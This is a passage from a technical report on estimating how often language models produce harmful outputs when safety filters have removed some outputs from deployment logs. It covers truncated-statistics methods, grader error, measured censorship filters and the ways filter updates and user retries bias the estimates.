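The bound is a worst-case guarantee that probably overstates the data needed, so it is not useful for deciding how many outputs to collect. A log of that size is enough whatever the features and intervals, but nobody has shown that a smaller one would fail. For normal distributions, the 2019 tournament works with about VC/ε + d²/ε² points, so most of the difference seems to come from the faster algorithm and its proof, not from a lack of information in the log.

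### The simulation

Kouridakis and colleagues also tested the method on synthetic data with ten features, drawn from a mixture of five normal distributions, and a filter that passed five separate intervals. They compared it with ordinary least squares and with the known-filter method, using first the true region and then a wrong one. They ran the experiment ten times and plotted the distance between the estimated and true coefficients after each gradient step.

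Least squares and the known-filter method with the wrong region both stayed far from the true coefficients. The new algorithm had to learn the filter, but in this case it converged to the true coefficients almost as fast as the method that knew the region. The bounds allow for far slower convergence.

This result is encouraging for an evaluator with a similar problem, but it comes from one design with one kind of filter. The synthetic scores also followed the theorem's model exactly, with linear effects, normal noise and a filter that acted on the score itself. A more informative test for deployment logs would start with a complete set of graded outputs, remove some with a real safety classifier, and compare the estimated harm rate with the true one.

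## Yes-or-no harm labels and rare harms

The algorithms in the previous section use the shape of the remaining severity scores to infer what the filter removed. Many evaluators have only yes-or-no labels, where a person or a grading model has marked each logged output as harmful or harmless. These labels don't form a bell curve that can be extended past a cut-off, so the evaluator loses the main source of information about the missing outputs.

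### What a filter does to a logistic regression

The usual model for a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression. It uses odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and assumes that

ln(odds of harm) = a + b·x,

where x describes the request. The intercept a sets the overall level of harm, and the slopes b describe how the odds differ between kinds of request.

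Suppose a filter passes 10% of harmful outputs and 99% of harmless ones, whatever the request. The odds of harm in the log are then 0.10/0.99, or about 0.101, times the true odds. Since ln(0.10/0.99) = −2.29, the log follows

ln(odds of harm in the log) = (a − 2.29) + b·x.

The intercept falls by 2.29 and the slopes stay the same. In the example with 1,000 ordinary and 100 risky requests, the expected numbers are as follows.

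| | Ordinary | Risky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs generated | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Harmful outputs generated | 22.75 | 50 | 72.75 |
| Harmless outputs in the log | 967.5 | 49.5 | 1,017 |
| Harmful outputs in the log | 2.275 | 5 | 7.275 |
| Pre-filter harm rate | 2.3% | 50% | 6.6% |
| Logged harm rate | 0.23% | 9.2% | 0.71% |

The odds of harm are 43 times higher for risky requests than for ordinary ones, both before filtering and in the log. An evaluator can therefore estimate this ratio exactly and still underestimate the harm rate by a factor of nine. Collecting more labels wouldn't correct the underestimate, because an unfiltered model with an intercept 2.29 lower could produce the same log, as in the earlier two-worlds example.

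The filter leaves the slopes unchanged only if it treats all kinds of request alike. If it passed 10% of the harmful outputs for ordinary requests but only 2% for risky ones, the odds ratio in the log would be about 9 instead of 43. Pass rates could easily differ like this if risky requests lead to more blatant harm, which a classifier catches more often.

Medical researchers rely on the same property of logistic regression in case-control studies. To study a rare cancer, they might recruit 500 people who have it and 500 who don't, then compare how many in each group smoked. Half of the sample has cancer because the researchers chose it that way, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common the cancer is. But *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies* (Prentice and Pyke, 1979) showed that researchers can fit the ordinary logistic model as if they had followed a random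 group of people over time, and the odds ratios and their standard errors will be right for large samples.

A filtered log is like a case-control study in which the sampling rate for cases is unknown. Medical researchers can often recover the intercept by getting the overall disease rate from a registry. An evaluator could similarly use the true harm rate for one kind of request. If a test without the filter showed that risky requests lead to harm half the time, comparing this with the 9.2% in the log would give the shift of 2.29 in log-odds. Adding that shift back to the log-odds for ordinary requests would give their correct harm rate of 2.3%.

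Survival models have a similar gap. Cox regression, a standard model of the time until an event such as death, multiplies a baseline risk shared by all patients by a factor that depends on each patient's features. *Efficient Learning of Survival Analysis Models Under Outcome-Dependent Truncation and Censoring* proves that gradient methods can recover the effects of the features from truncated data if the analyst knows the baseline. Without the baseline, the data may not determine the model. The paper suggests taking the baseline from a large disease registry and using the smaller, truncated study to estimate only the effects of the features.

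### Using counts of blocked outputs by kind of request

A log that keeps the requests behind blocked outputs can sometimes restore the intercept without an outside figure. Let u be the number of harmful outputs generated for each one in the log, and v the same for harmless outputs. The evaluator knows how many outputs of each kind the model generated, so the table gives two equations:

2.275·u + 967.5·v = 1,000 for ordinary requests,

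5·u + 49.5·v = 100 for risky requests.

The solution is u = 10 and v = 1.01, so the filter passes 10% of harmful outputs and 99% of harmless ones. A single total count of blocked outputs couldn't determine both rates, because it would give only one equation for two unknowns.

The calculation works because the two kinds of request have different harm rates and the filter treats them alike. If the filter were stricter with risky requests, the equations would still have a solution, but it would be wrong. The estimate is also imprecise because the log is so small. Chance could easily produce three or seven harmful risky outputs instead of five, which would change u to about 17 or 7.

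### Labels with a known acceptance region

When the evaluator knows the filter's rule, yes-or-no labels can be enough. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Regression and Classification from Truncated Samples* (Ilyas, Zampetakis and Daskalakis, 2020) assumes that each case has a hidden numerical score, equal to a linear function of its features plus noise. The filter acts on that score. If the case passes, the evaluator sees its features and whether the score was above a threshold. Normally distributed noise gives probit regression, and logistically distributed noise gives logistic regression.

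The correction again models the probability of a "harmful" label in the log as the chance that an output is harmful and passes the filter, divided by the chance that it passes. Suppose that risky outputs have normally distributed scores with standard deviation 1, that outputs scoring above 2 are harmful, and that the filter removes those scoring above 3. If the mean is 2, then 34% of risky outputs are harmful and pass, and 84% of risky outputs pass, so 41% of the risky outputs in the log are harmful. An evaluator who knows the cut-off can work backwards from that 41% to the mean of 2, and so to the true harm rate of 50%.

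The calculation depends on the filter's cut-off, which can't be determined from yes-or-no labels. An observed rate of 41% implies a true rate of 73% if the filter removes outputs scoring above 2.5, and 41% if it removes those scoring above 4. If the logs contained scores instead, the evaluator could see the cut-off because no scores would appear above it.

Fitting the model is also harder than with scores, because the loss (the negative of the log-likelihood) isn't always convex, so moving downhill may not reach the minimum. Ilyas's *Recent work in Truncated Statistics* gives an example from logistic regression with a single feature and a filter that passes scores from −1 to 3. But within a suitably restricted set of coefficients, the downhill direction still points partly toward the solution. The algorithm takes steps whose length doesn't depend on how steep the loss is, so it doesn't get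 stuck where the loss is nearly flat.

The guarantee requires both labels to have at least some minimum chance α of appearing for every possible request. The number of steps is then polynomial in 1/α, the number of features and the inverse of the permitted error. A filter that removes exactly the harmful outputs violates this requirement because every logged label is "harmless", and any coefficients then fit the log perfectly. With severity scores and a known cut-off, the evaluator could recover the true rate of 6.6% from such a log.

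The experiments don't test whether the method recovers a rate. One used synthetic data with ten features and measured the cosine similarity between the estimated and true coefficients, which compares their directions but not their sizes. Another left out songs recorded before a given year and measured how accurately a model predicted from a song's attributes whether it was from before 1996. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare harms because if 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, a model that labels every output harmless is 99.99% accurate.

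### Labels with an unknown acceptance region

In February 2026, Kouridakis and colleagues named logistic regression with an unknown region as a natural next step after their linear result. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a solution. *Fast algorithms for learning a Gaussian under halfspace truncation* (June 2026) covers normal distributions cut by a single flat boundary. *Efficient Learning of Truncated Boolean Product Distributions* (July 2026) covers lists of independent yes-or-no variables, and its survey of earlier work includes normal distributions and exponential families with unknown regions, but no logistic regression. The October paper on survival models credits Ilyas and colleagues for the known-filter case and, for unknown filters, cites only the 2024 and 2026 papers by Lee, Kouridakis and their colleagues.

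An older method handles yes-or-no labels and an unknown filter, but in an easier setting. Daskalakis's *Reducing ML Bias using Truncated Statistics* describes training a classifier on a biased set of labeled photographs when the filter depends on the photograph and not directly on its label. The method also needs a large set of unlabeled, unfiltered photographs. An evaluator who had a comparable set of unfiltered outputs could estimate the harm rate by grading them.

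The interval-finding step of the 2026 linear algorithm looks for gaps between logged scores, so it can't be used with yes-or-no labels. Labels from only two kinds of request can't replace it, because they provide only two harm rates, while the evaluator has to estimate a mean for each kind of request and at least one cut-off. Labels from many kinds of request might in principle determine the cut-off if a linear formula relates their means.

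No method works for every filter, though. The filter that passes 10% of harmful outputs and 99% of harmless ones leaves an exactly logistic curve, which can't be distinguished from an unfiltered one. Under a probit model, the filtered curve would no longer be exactly probit, so a large log with many kinds of request would contain some information about the shift. But matched probit and logistic curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, so the estimated harm rate would depend on a choice between two models that can't be distinguished with most data.

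### Guarantees that are too loose for rare harms

Even with continuous scores, the theorems on learning a filter guarantee little about rare harms, because they limit the error as a share of all outputs. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, the filter removes all of these, and the evaluator's estimated region wrongly includes every one of them. The region then misclassifies 0.01% of outputs, which is one hundredth of the error that a 1% guarantee allows.

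Ruling it out requires a permitted error ε below 10^−4. If we set s = 1 and ignore constants and the filter's complexity, Lee and colleagues' bound of (εs)^(−2q) grows as follows.

| Permitted error ε | Outputs needed if q = 1 | Outputs needed if q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10^4 | 10^8 |
| 0.01% | 10^8 | 10^16 |
| 0.001% | 10^10 | 10^20 |

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people query language models billions of times a day. At ten billion queries a day, collecting 10^8 outputs would take about a quarter of an hour and collecting 10^16 would take 2,700 years. The larger sample size is more relevant if the reference distribution comes from a fitted bell curve, because even a small error in the curve's mean rules out q = 1.

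These figures are again worst cases. With q = 1, adding the earlier condition on the reference lowers the requirement for ε = 10^−4 from 10^8 to about 10^4. For comparison, an evaluator who could sample before the filter would find about 100 harmful outputs in a million, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%.

### Small errors in the curve and large errors in the tail

Even with a good estimate of the region, the evaluator must extend a fitted curve into the part that the filter hid. Suppose the severity scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an output is harmful if it scores above 4. Slightly different assumptions then give very different harm rates.

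| Distribution of scores | Share above 4 | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.0032% | 1 |
| Normal, mean 0.1, standard deviation 1 | 0.0048% | 1.5 times |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1.1 | 0.014% | 4.4 times |
| Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom, scaled to standard deviation 1 | 0.18% | 57 times |

An error of 0.1 in the mean increases this harm rate by half, although it would increase the share of scores above 0 only from 50% to 54%. To estimate the harm rate to within 10%, the evaluator would have to know the mean to within about 0.023. With a known filter, that takes about 20 times as much data as knowing the mean to within 0.1. Under the bound for an unknown filter, halving the error takes 65,000 times as much data, so the same improvement takes about 20 billion times as much.

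The standard deviation matters even more. The 2026 linear algorithm assumes a standard deviation of 1. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.1, it will underestimate the harm rate by a factor of more than four, even if everything else works perfectly.

More data can reduce errors in the mean and standard deviation, but it can't correct a wrong choice of curve. Student's t distribution is bell-shaped like the normal but has heavier tails. In the table, both have the same mean and standard deviation, and the share of outputs below any score differs between them by at most about 4 percentage points. With enough outputs, an evaluator could detect that difference in the middle of the distribution, but a curve that fits well there may still be wrong above the filter's cut-off.

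The tail may also come from a group of requests that the evaluator doesn't know about. Suppose one output in 1,000 responds to a new jailbreak, and these outputs have a mean score of 4. Half of them are harmful, which raises the overall harm rate from 0.0032% to 0.053%. If the filter removes everything above 2, only about one logged output in 43,000 comes from the jailbreak. The logged scores would look like a normal distribution with its top cut off, so the evaluator's estimate would be too low by a factor of 17.

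Extreme value theory, the usual approach to estimating tails, fits a curve to only the highest observed values and extrapolates from it, which avoids assuming a shape for the whole distribution. Angell and colleagues used it successfully to predict average and worst-case harm on new requests from estimates for a test set. But they could sample the models freely, whereas a safety filter removes the high values this method depends on.

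Their results also show that a small sample can miss a lot of harm. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When the models answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at each step, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Even harmless-looking rewording changed the chance of harm for some requests by several orders of magnitude. A regression whose only feature is the request's category would miss this variation, which is another reason for the tail to be heavier than the fitted curve.

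The grading model in these experiments gave scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the researchers counted outputs scoring 0.75 or higher as harmful. A filter that blocked all harmful outputs would leave only three distinct scores in the log. Many different curves could fit three points, so a grader like this is not much more useful to an evaluator than yes-or-no labels.

### When the grader makes more errors than the model

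So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. Now suppose that a grading model assigns them, flagging 90% of harmful outputs (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate), and that the true harm rate is 0.01%. Out of a million outputs, 100 are harmful and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless outputs. The measured harm rate is therefore 0.11%, eleven times the true rate, and 92% of the flagged outputs are harmless.

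The standard correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, is

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

Here the formula gives (0.109% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.01%, which is correct. But the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers. If the evaluator believed the false-positive rate was 0.09%, the estimate would double to 0.021%, and at 0.11% it would be negative. To measure the false-positive rate precisely enough to estimate the harm rate within about 10%, people would have to check the grader's decisions on about ten million harmless outputs.

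Having people read only the 1,090 flagged outputs takes much less work. They would find the 90 harmful ones, and dividing 90 by the sensitivity of 90% gives an estimate of 100 harmful outputs in the log. The evaluator then needs to know only the sensitivity, and can estimate it from a test on known harmful outputs if those resemble the harmful outputs in the log.

The reassuring result about slopes also fails when the grader makes errors. Suppose 0.01% of ordinary requests lead to harm and the odds of harm are 43 times as high for risky requests, giving them a harm rate of about 0.43%. The grader would flag 0.11% of ordinary outputs and 0.48% of risky ones, an odds ratio of only 4.5. The evaluator would still rank the two kinds of request correctly but would greatly underestimate the difference between them.

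Filtering makes the correction harder because it removes harmful outputs and leaves most of the false positives. If the filter passes 10% of harmful outputs and 99% of harmless ones, the log of a million generated outputs contains 10 harmful outputs. The grader flags 9 of these and about 990 harmless ones. The total varies by chance by about ±32, so even an evaluator who knew both of the grader's error rates exactly couldn't distinguish 10 harmful outputs from none by counting flags.

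### Why logged outputs are a poor test of the grader

An evaluator can normally test a grader only on logged outputs, and the grader's error rates may be different on the outputs that the filter removed. The harmful outputs in a log are the ones the filter missed. If the grader detects harm in much the same way as the filter, it will tend to miss them too.

Suppose half of all harmful outputs are blatant and half are subtle. The filter passes 2% of the blatant ones and 18% of the subtle ones, or 10% overall. The grader catches 99% of blatant harm and 60% of subtle harm. In the log, 90% of the harmful outputs are subtle, so the grader's sensitivity on logged harmful outputs is 64%. On the blocked harmful outputs, it would be 81%.

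The difference in false positives can be much larger. Harmless outputs that a filter blocks, such as a medical answer about overdoses or an explanation of how a computer virus works, often look harmful, and a grader may well misjudge them too. In the example with a million outputs, the filter blocks 90 harmful outputs and about 10,000 harmless ones. Suppose the evaluator later gets access to all of these, and the grader flags 30% of the harmless ones instead of the 0.1% measured on the log. It would flag about 3,080 outputs in total. The standard correction with the log's error rates would then give an estimate of about 3,400 harmful outputs, 38 times the true number.

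## Filters that read the whole text, act at random or change

The 2026 regression method assumes that the filter applies one fixed rule to one score, and that the logged outputs are independent draws from a single distribution. A real safety filter computes its own score from the prompt and the response, its owner updates it, and users react to it.

### Regions in many dimensions

An evaluator can describe a text by d numbers, such as topic scores or the coordinates a language model assigns to it. The acceptance region is then a set in d-dimensional space, not a few intervals on a line. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that for some simple regions of this kind, a broad class of algorithms can't compute the mean efficiently even when the log contains enough information to find it.

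The class consists of *statistical-query* algorithms, which use averages over the logged distribution instead of individual outputs. The algorithm picks a function with values between −1 and 1 and receives its average, with an error of up to a chosen tolerance τ. Averaging the function over about 1/τ² logged outputs gives this accuracy, so a small tolerance corresponds to a large log. Least squares, moment methods and gradient descent can all run on such averages.

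In the hard case, the unfiltered features are independent normal variables with variance 1. Their means are zero except along one hidden direction, A, where the mean is ε. The filter uses A and a second hidden direction, B. It blocks an output when A falls in one set of intervals, T, and B falls in another, U, so the blocked region is a grid of small rectangles. B falls in U for a share √ε of all outputs, and removing those outputs would leave the first k moments of B unchanged. To someone who looks only at A, the filter seems to remove a random share √ε of the outputs in T. Removing them makes the first k moments of A match those of a normal variable with mean zero.

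An algorithm that checks only those moments therefore can't distinguish the log from an unfiltered one centred on zero. Hiding the shift takes little filtering, since the rectangles contain at most a fraction ε^0.8 of the outputs, or 2.5% when ε is 0.01. Higher moments would reveal the filter, but an algorithm that isn't given the hidden directions has to search for them. With 100 features, there are 171,700 third-order moments and about 330 billion eighth-order ones. The theorem shows that the algorithm needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of d, or a tolerance so small that the log must contain about d^k outputs, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Since k can grow as a power of 1/ε, the number of outputs needed in the second case can grow as d^poly(1/ε).

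The exponent grows slowly, though, because the theorem requires k to be at most c/ε^0.15 for some small constant c. Even if c were 1, k could be at most about 2 for an error of 0.01 and about 8 for an error of one in a million. The earlier example of a rare harm needed an estimate of the mean accurate to within about 0.02, and the theorem rules out very little at that accuracy.

The theorem also doesn't cover algorithms that use individual outputs in ways that can't be reproduced with averages. *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2025) concerns another class of tests for the same hidden-direction problem, those that compare a polynomial with a threshold, but no unconditional result covers every algorithm. The filter in the proof cancels the moments almost exactly, which nobody who trains a safety classifier is trying to do. The theorem is a good reason not to expect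 one fast method for all simple regions, but a weaker reason to give up on a particular filter.

### A single linear cut

The problem is much easier when the unfiltered distribution is normal and the filter blocks an output if a weighted sum of its features exceeds a limit. Such a filter keeps only the outputs on one side of a flat boundary, a region called a halfspace. As we saw earlier, nobody can learn this boundary from passing outputs alone if the unfiltered distribution could be anything. *Fast algorithms for learning a Gaussian under halfspace truncation* (Liu, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the distribution is normal, the filter makes the distribution almost no harder to learn.

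The method relies on skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is. A normal distribution has none, so any skewness in the log must come from the cut. The amount of skewness depends only on how many standard deviations the cut is from the mean.

| Cut-off above the mean | Share removed | Skewness of what remains | Outputs needed to tell it from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −1.00 | about 25 |
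| 1 | 16% | −0.59 | about 70 |
| 2 | 2.3% | −0.22 | about 500 |
| 3 | 0.13% | −0.04 | about 18,000 |

(The last column is a rough calculation for one feature, at two standard errors.)

In the running example, the logged scores of the risky outputs have a mean of 1.20, a standard deviation of 0.60 and a skewness of −1.00 after a cut-off at 2. The evaluator can work out the original mean from these figures without already knowing the cut-off or the original standard deviation. The skewness implies that the cut was at the original mean. Such a cut shrinks the standard deviation to 0.60 of its original value and lowers the mean by 0.80 original standard deviations, so the original standard deviation was 1 and the original mean was 2.

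With many features, the third moments also give the direction in which the cut shifted the data. If the features are correlated, this direction differs from that of the filter's weights, because removing outputs with high values of one feature also removes high values of any feature that rises with it. Multiplying the shift direction by the inverse of the logged covariance matrix gives the filter's weights.

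If the filter removes at least 1% of outputs, the method needs about d²/ε² logged outputs for d features and an error of ε, which is as few as the task needs without a filter. For weaker filters, the guarantee worsens to d²/ε⁴ because there is less skewness to measure. The method takes about as long to run as computing a covariance matrix.

A halfspace can involve the request as well as the score, so this result covers a filter whose cut-off becomes steadily stricter as some feature of the request increases. The 2026 regression method doesn't allow such a filter, but the method in *Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians* does.

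The method's main weakness is that it assumes the unfiltered scores are normally distributed. If they had a skewness of −0.22 for some unrelated reason, the method would estimate that a filter had removed 2.3% of them. A small share of bad records can also distort the estimate. In the version that Liu and colleagues designed to withstand corrupted data, the error grows roughly as √(d·η), where d is the number of features and η is the share of corrupted records. With 100 features, one bad record in 10,000 could shift the estimate by about 0.1, ignoring constants.

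### A filter with its own score

A filter may apply a fixed cut-off to its own score instead of the evaluator's. In the running example, suppose the filter's score equals the evaluator's score plus an independent normal error with standard deviation 1, and the filter blocks everything it scores above 2. It then passes 84% of the outputs that the evaluator scores at 1, half of those at 2, and 16% of those at 3. Even if the filter is deterministic, on the evaluator's scale it has a pass probability, f(y), instead of an acceptance region.

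The log now contains about 921 ordinary outputs and 50 risky ones. About 21 of these outputs are harmful, a logged harm rate of 2.1%. The highest logged score is typically around 3.2, with no sharp edge at 2. An evaluator who took 3.2 as a fixed cut-off and applied the known-filter correction would estimate a pre-filter harm rate of 3.4%, about half the true 6.6%.

More data wouldn't help. If p(y) is the density of scores before filtering and α is the pass rate, the density of logged scores is

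g(y) = f(y)·p(y)/α.

A larger log gives a more precise estimate of g, but the log depends on f and p only through their product. This is why the two worlds described earlier could produce the same log and the same count. If outputs had any other density q(y), a filter that passed a share f(y)·p(y)/q(y) of each output y would produce the same log and count, provided that this share never exceeded 1.

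For example, the log and the count would be the same if the risky outputs had a mean of 1 instead of 2 and the filter passed a share e^(y−1.5)·f(y) of them, which is never more than 85%. But only 16% of risky outputs would then be harmful, instead of half.

This second filter blocks 78% of outputs that score 0 and only 18% of those that score 2, which would be strange for a safety classifier. The evaluator could rule it out by assuming that more severe outputs are never more likely to pass. That assumption still allows a higher mean. If the mean were 2.5, so that 69% of risky outputs were harmful, a filter that grows stricter with severity could leave a log that differs only among the mildest 1% or so of risky outputs. But the model would have had to generate about 400 risky outputs instead of 100, so a count of generated outputs would distinguish the two cases. An evaluator who has such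 a count for each kind of request, and who assumes normal scores and a filter that is never more likely to pass more severe outputs, can therefore narrow the range considerably.

### How consistent real filters are

The best measurements of consistency come from Chinese chat services. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They wrote 80 politically sensitive queries in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and sent each of the 240 versions to each service five times. They recorded the traffic between the browser and the server to tell whether a service had stopped the query, stopped the process during a web search, or withdrawn a response the model had begun to write.

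If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a query at the input once, it did so in all five runs. Output blocking was much less consistent. Of the 349 cases in which a service blocked the output for a query at least once, it blocked the output every time in only 29 (8%).

An output filter with a fixed rule can still block the same query inconsistently, because the model writes a different answer each time and the filter may block only some of them. Ablove and colleagues found that queries whose answers nearly always contain sensitive material were blocked more consistently. One example is "Who is the leader of China?", which makes DeepSeek's model name Xi Jinping. An evaluator who classifies outputs only by their requests should therefore expect an output filter to look random. Using the responses too may reveal a clearer rule, but these filters enforce political censorship, and there's no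 reason for their decisions to follow a severity score.

Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 queries at least once, while Doubao blocked 14. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same queries at the input in both forms of Chinese, but a largely different set in English. Input blocks did not seem to depend on location, since tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan gave consistent results for the four services.

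At the same conference, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues reported on more than 700,000 replies from 15 models to sensitive statements in 13 languages (*There is No War in Ba Sing Se*). They counted refusals and evasive answers rather than removals by a separate filter, but an unlogged refusal leaves the same kind of gap. Together, refusals and evasive answers made up 33.8% of replies to statements in Zulu, 27.6% in German and 22.4% in Portuguese.

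They also queried the online models through connections in 12 countries. The rate was highest from Russia, at 33.0%, compared with an average of 29.8%. Some of this difference may come from the mix of models, because the OpenAI and Google models in the study weren't available from Russia, and GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate. Comparing countries within one model avoids this problem. When queried from India, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused or evaded more than 50% of statements about German politics, compared with about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. The levels are less certain than the differences, because one classifier for evasive answers flagged 54% of replies and the other two flagged about 16%.

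Differences like these can make a fixed filter look random in a pooled log. Suppose the cut-off is 2 in one language and 1 in another, and the model generates the same number of outputs with the same scores in both. The pooled log then contains only half of the outputs that scored between 1 and 2, and there is no gap for the interval method to find. Splitting the log by language gives each part a fixed rule again, but it also leaves a smaller sample for each language, which matters most for the rarely used ones.

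### Requests that never reach the model

If an input filter blocks every request of some kind, the log contains no outputs for that kind of request, however large it grows.

This is the limiting case of the earlier example with ten kinds of request, where outputs of the tenth kind almost never passed. Kouridakis and colleagues show that the two possible means for that kind produce logged distributions that differ by at most the kind's share of the log. If that share is zero, it is impossible to tell from any log which mean is correct.

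The pre-filter harm rate excludes requests stopped at the input, so their absence matters only when estimating how the model would behave with the input filter switched off. Suppose the filter stops 1% of requests and the model's harm rate on the rest is 0.1%. Without the filter, the rate could be anywhere from 0.099% to 1.099%, and any estimate within that range would depend entirely on assumptions about requests the model never answered.

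A regression program may hide this problem. If the stopped requests differ from the remaining ones in a feature that also varies among the remaining ones, such as length, the program will extend its fitted line to the stopped requests and produce an estimate for them. The log contains no data for checking whether that estimate is accurate.

### Updates to the filter

Filters also change while a log accumulates, sometimes without notice. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that asks models every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages about social issues. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse substantially more pages related to Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse pages about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. The models' names stayed the same, so the model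 field in a log wouldn't reveal either change.

In the first round, the stated reason for 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals was the length of the text, so not every refusal in this test reflects a policy on content. But a change in which outputs are missing from the log matters to an evaluator whatever the cause.

Suppose the cut-off in the running example is 2 for the first half of the requests and 3 for the second half. The pooled log has scores up to 3 with no gap, because outputs from the second half fill the range from 2 to 3. An evaluator who assumed a cut-off of 3 throughout would estimate a risky mean of 1.72 instead of 2 and a harm rate of 4.7% instead of 6.6%. Splitting the log at the date of the update removes this error. A known update can also provide information about the blocked outputs, as a later section explains. If the date is unknown, a sudden change in the distribution of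 scores may suggest it, but a change in what users ask could look the same.

### Users who try again

When a filter blocks an output, users often reword the request and send it again. Because the block caused the second request, the logged outputs are no longer independent draws from one distribution. Ablove and colleagues opened a new chat for every query to avoid such effects, but a deployment log includes them.

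Suppose the evaluator knows that the cut-off is 2. Each user whose risky request is blocked tries once more with milder wording, which lowers the mean score from 2 to 1. Of 100 risky requests, 50 pass the filter the first time, and 42 of the 50 second attempts also pass. The evaluator finds 92 risky outputs with an average score of 0.98, fits a single bell curve to them, and concludes that 30% of risky outputs were harmful before filtering. The true rate across all 150 attempts was 39%, with 50% of the first attempts and 16% of the second attempts producing harmful outputs.

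If the ordinary users don't retry, the estimated harm rate across all requests is 5.5%. The true rate is 7.0% of all outputs generated, or 6.6% of first attempts. These two true rates differ because the filter causes retries, which change the harm rate before filtering. An evaluator who wants to know how the model would behave without the filter needs the 6.6%, since there would then have been no second attempts.

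Retries also make an estimate look more precise than it is. One persistent user can add dozens of nearly identical outputs to the log, but the usual standard error formulas assume that outputs are independent. If the log identifies users, grouping the outputs by user when calculating the standard error corrects for this.

The bias is harder to remove. If the log keeps a marker for each blocked output, the evaluator can drop every output that follows a block in the same conversation. In the example, this leaves the 50 risky outputs that passed on the first attempt, and the known-filter method again gives a mean of 2. Under truncation there are no markers, so the evaluator cannot tell a successful second attempt from a first one.

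## Testing the estimate and reporting it

All of these methods produce an estimate even when their assumptions are wrong, so an evaluator needs ways to check the estimate before publishing it. The first check is whether a filter removed any outputs.

### Detecting that a filter acted

Detecting a filter can take much less data than learning its rule, if the evaluator knows how the scores were distributed before filtering. *Testing Convex Truncation* (De, Nadimpalli and Servedio, 2023) studies data with n independent features, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The filter, if there is one, keeps only the points in a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the region is also symmetric about the origin, filtering pulls the data inward, so the test checks whether the average squared distance from the origin is below n, its expected value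 without a filter. For other convex regions, the test also checks whether the centre of the data has moved. Both tests need about n/ε² points to detect a filter that removed a share ε of the data, while the known methods for learning a convex region need roughly n^√n.

With one severity score and the filter's cut-off at 2, the average squared score falls from 1 to 0.89. About 650 logged scores are enough to distinguish the two averages at two standard errors.

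A filter that hides only scores from 2 to 3 leaves a region in two pieces, which isn't convex. *Detecting Low-Degree Truncation* (De, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a test that allows any region where some polynomial of degree d is at least zero. This region qualifies because (x−2)(x−3) is negative only between 2 and 3. The test uses the averages of products of up to d features. If the features are independent coin flips with values of 1 and −1, all of these averages are zero without a filter, and a filter of this kind must shift them by some minimum total amount. The test needs about n^(d/2)/ε² points, and for filters that remove about half of the data, no test can improve on n^(d/2) by more than a constant factor.

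Both tests depend on knowing the unfiltered distribution. If the scores were unfiltered but had a standard deviation of 0.94, their average square would also be about 0.89, and the first test would give a false positive.

Lee and colleagues need only samples from the unfiltered distribution, or from a reference distribution that satisfies the smoothness condition. Their method learns the acceptance region and reports a filter if the region excludes a large enough share of outputs. It works for many more kinds of distribution and filter, but it loses the saving in data because it has to learn the region. For convex regions, it again needs about n^√n points.

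An evaluator can't settle the question with an approximate reference alone, because the reference may include scores that the model never produces. The evaluator also has to know which parts of the reference the model would have produced.

### Small filters are nearly invisible

All three papers assume that the filter removed some minimum share of outputs. The total variation distance between the filtered and unfiltered distributions equals the share removed, and any test that is right nine times in ten needs at least about one divided by that share in samples. The number of samples needed therefore grows without limit as the share approaches zero.

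If scores are normal and the filter hides the most severe 1 in 10,000 outputs, the cut-off is about 3.72. The average squared score falls by only 0.0015, so the first test would need about 3.7 million logged scores. A perfect reference doesn't help much either, because the evaluator would need about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance that at least one falls in the hidden region. One draw there would prove nothing, since many ordinary gaps between logged scores also contain a draw or two.

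A test that finds no filter is weak evidence about rare harms. If 1 in 10,000 logged outputs is harmful, a filter that removes 1 in 10,000 outputs could be removing half of all harmful outputs.

### Looking for a cut at the top of the scale

Insurers face a similar problem with very large claims, and their test requires assumptions only about the largest values. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, assume that the chance of a loss above x falls roughly as x^(−1/ξ) for large x, where a larger ξ means a heavier tail. Such a tail forms a straight line when the logarithm of each loss is plotted against the logarithm of its rank. If something cuts off the tail, the line bends near the largest losses. For German flood losses from 1980 to 2013, the bend starts at the 15 largest annual losses.

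The method also estimates D, the number of hidden cases for each observed one. With n observations, of which the analyst uses the k largest,

D = (k/n) · (R^(−1/ξ) − 1/k) / (1 − R^(−1/ξ)),

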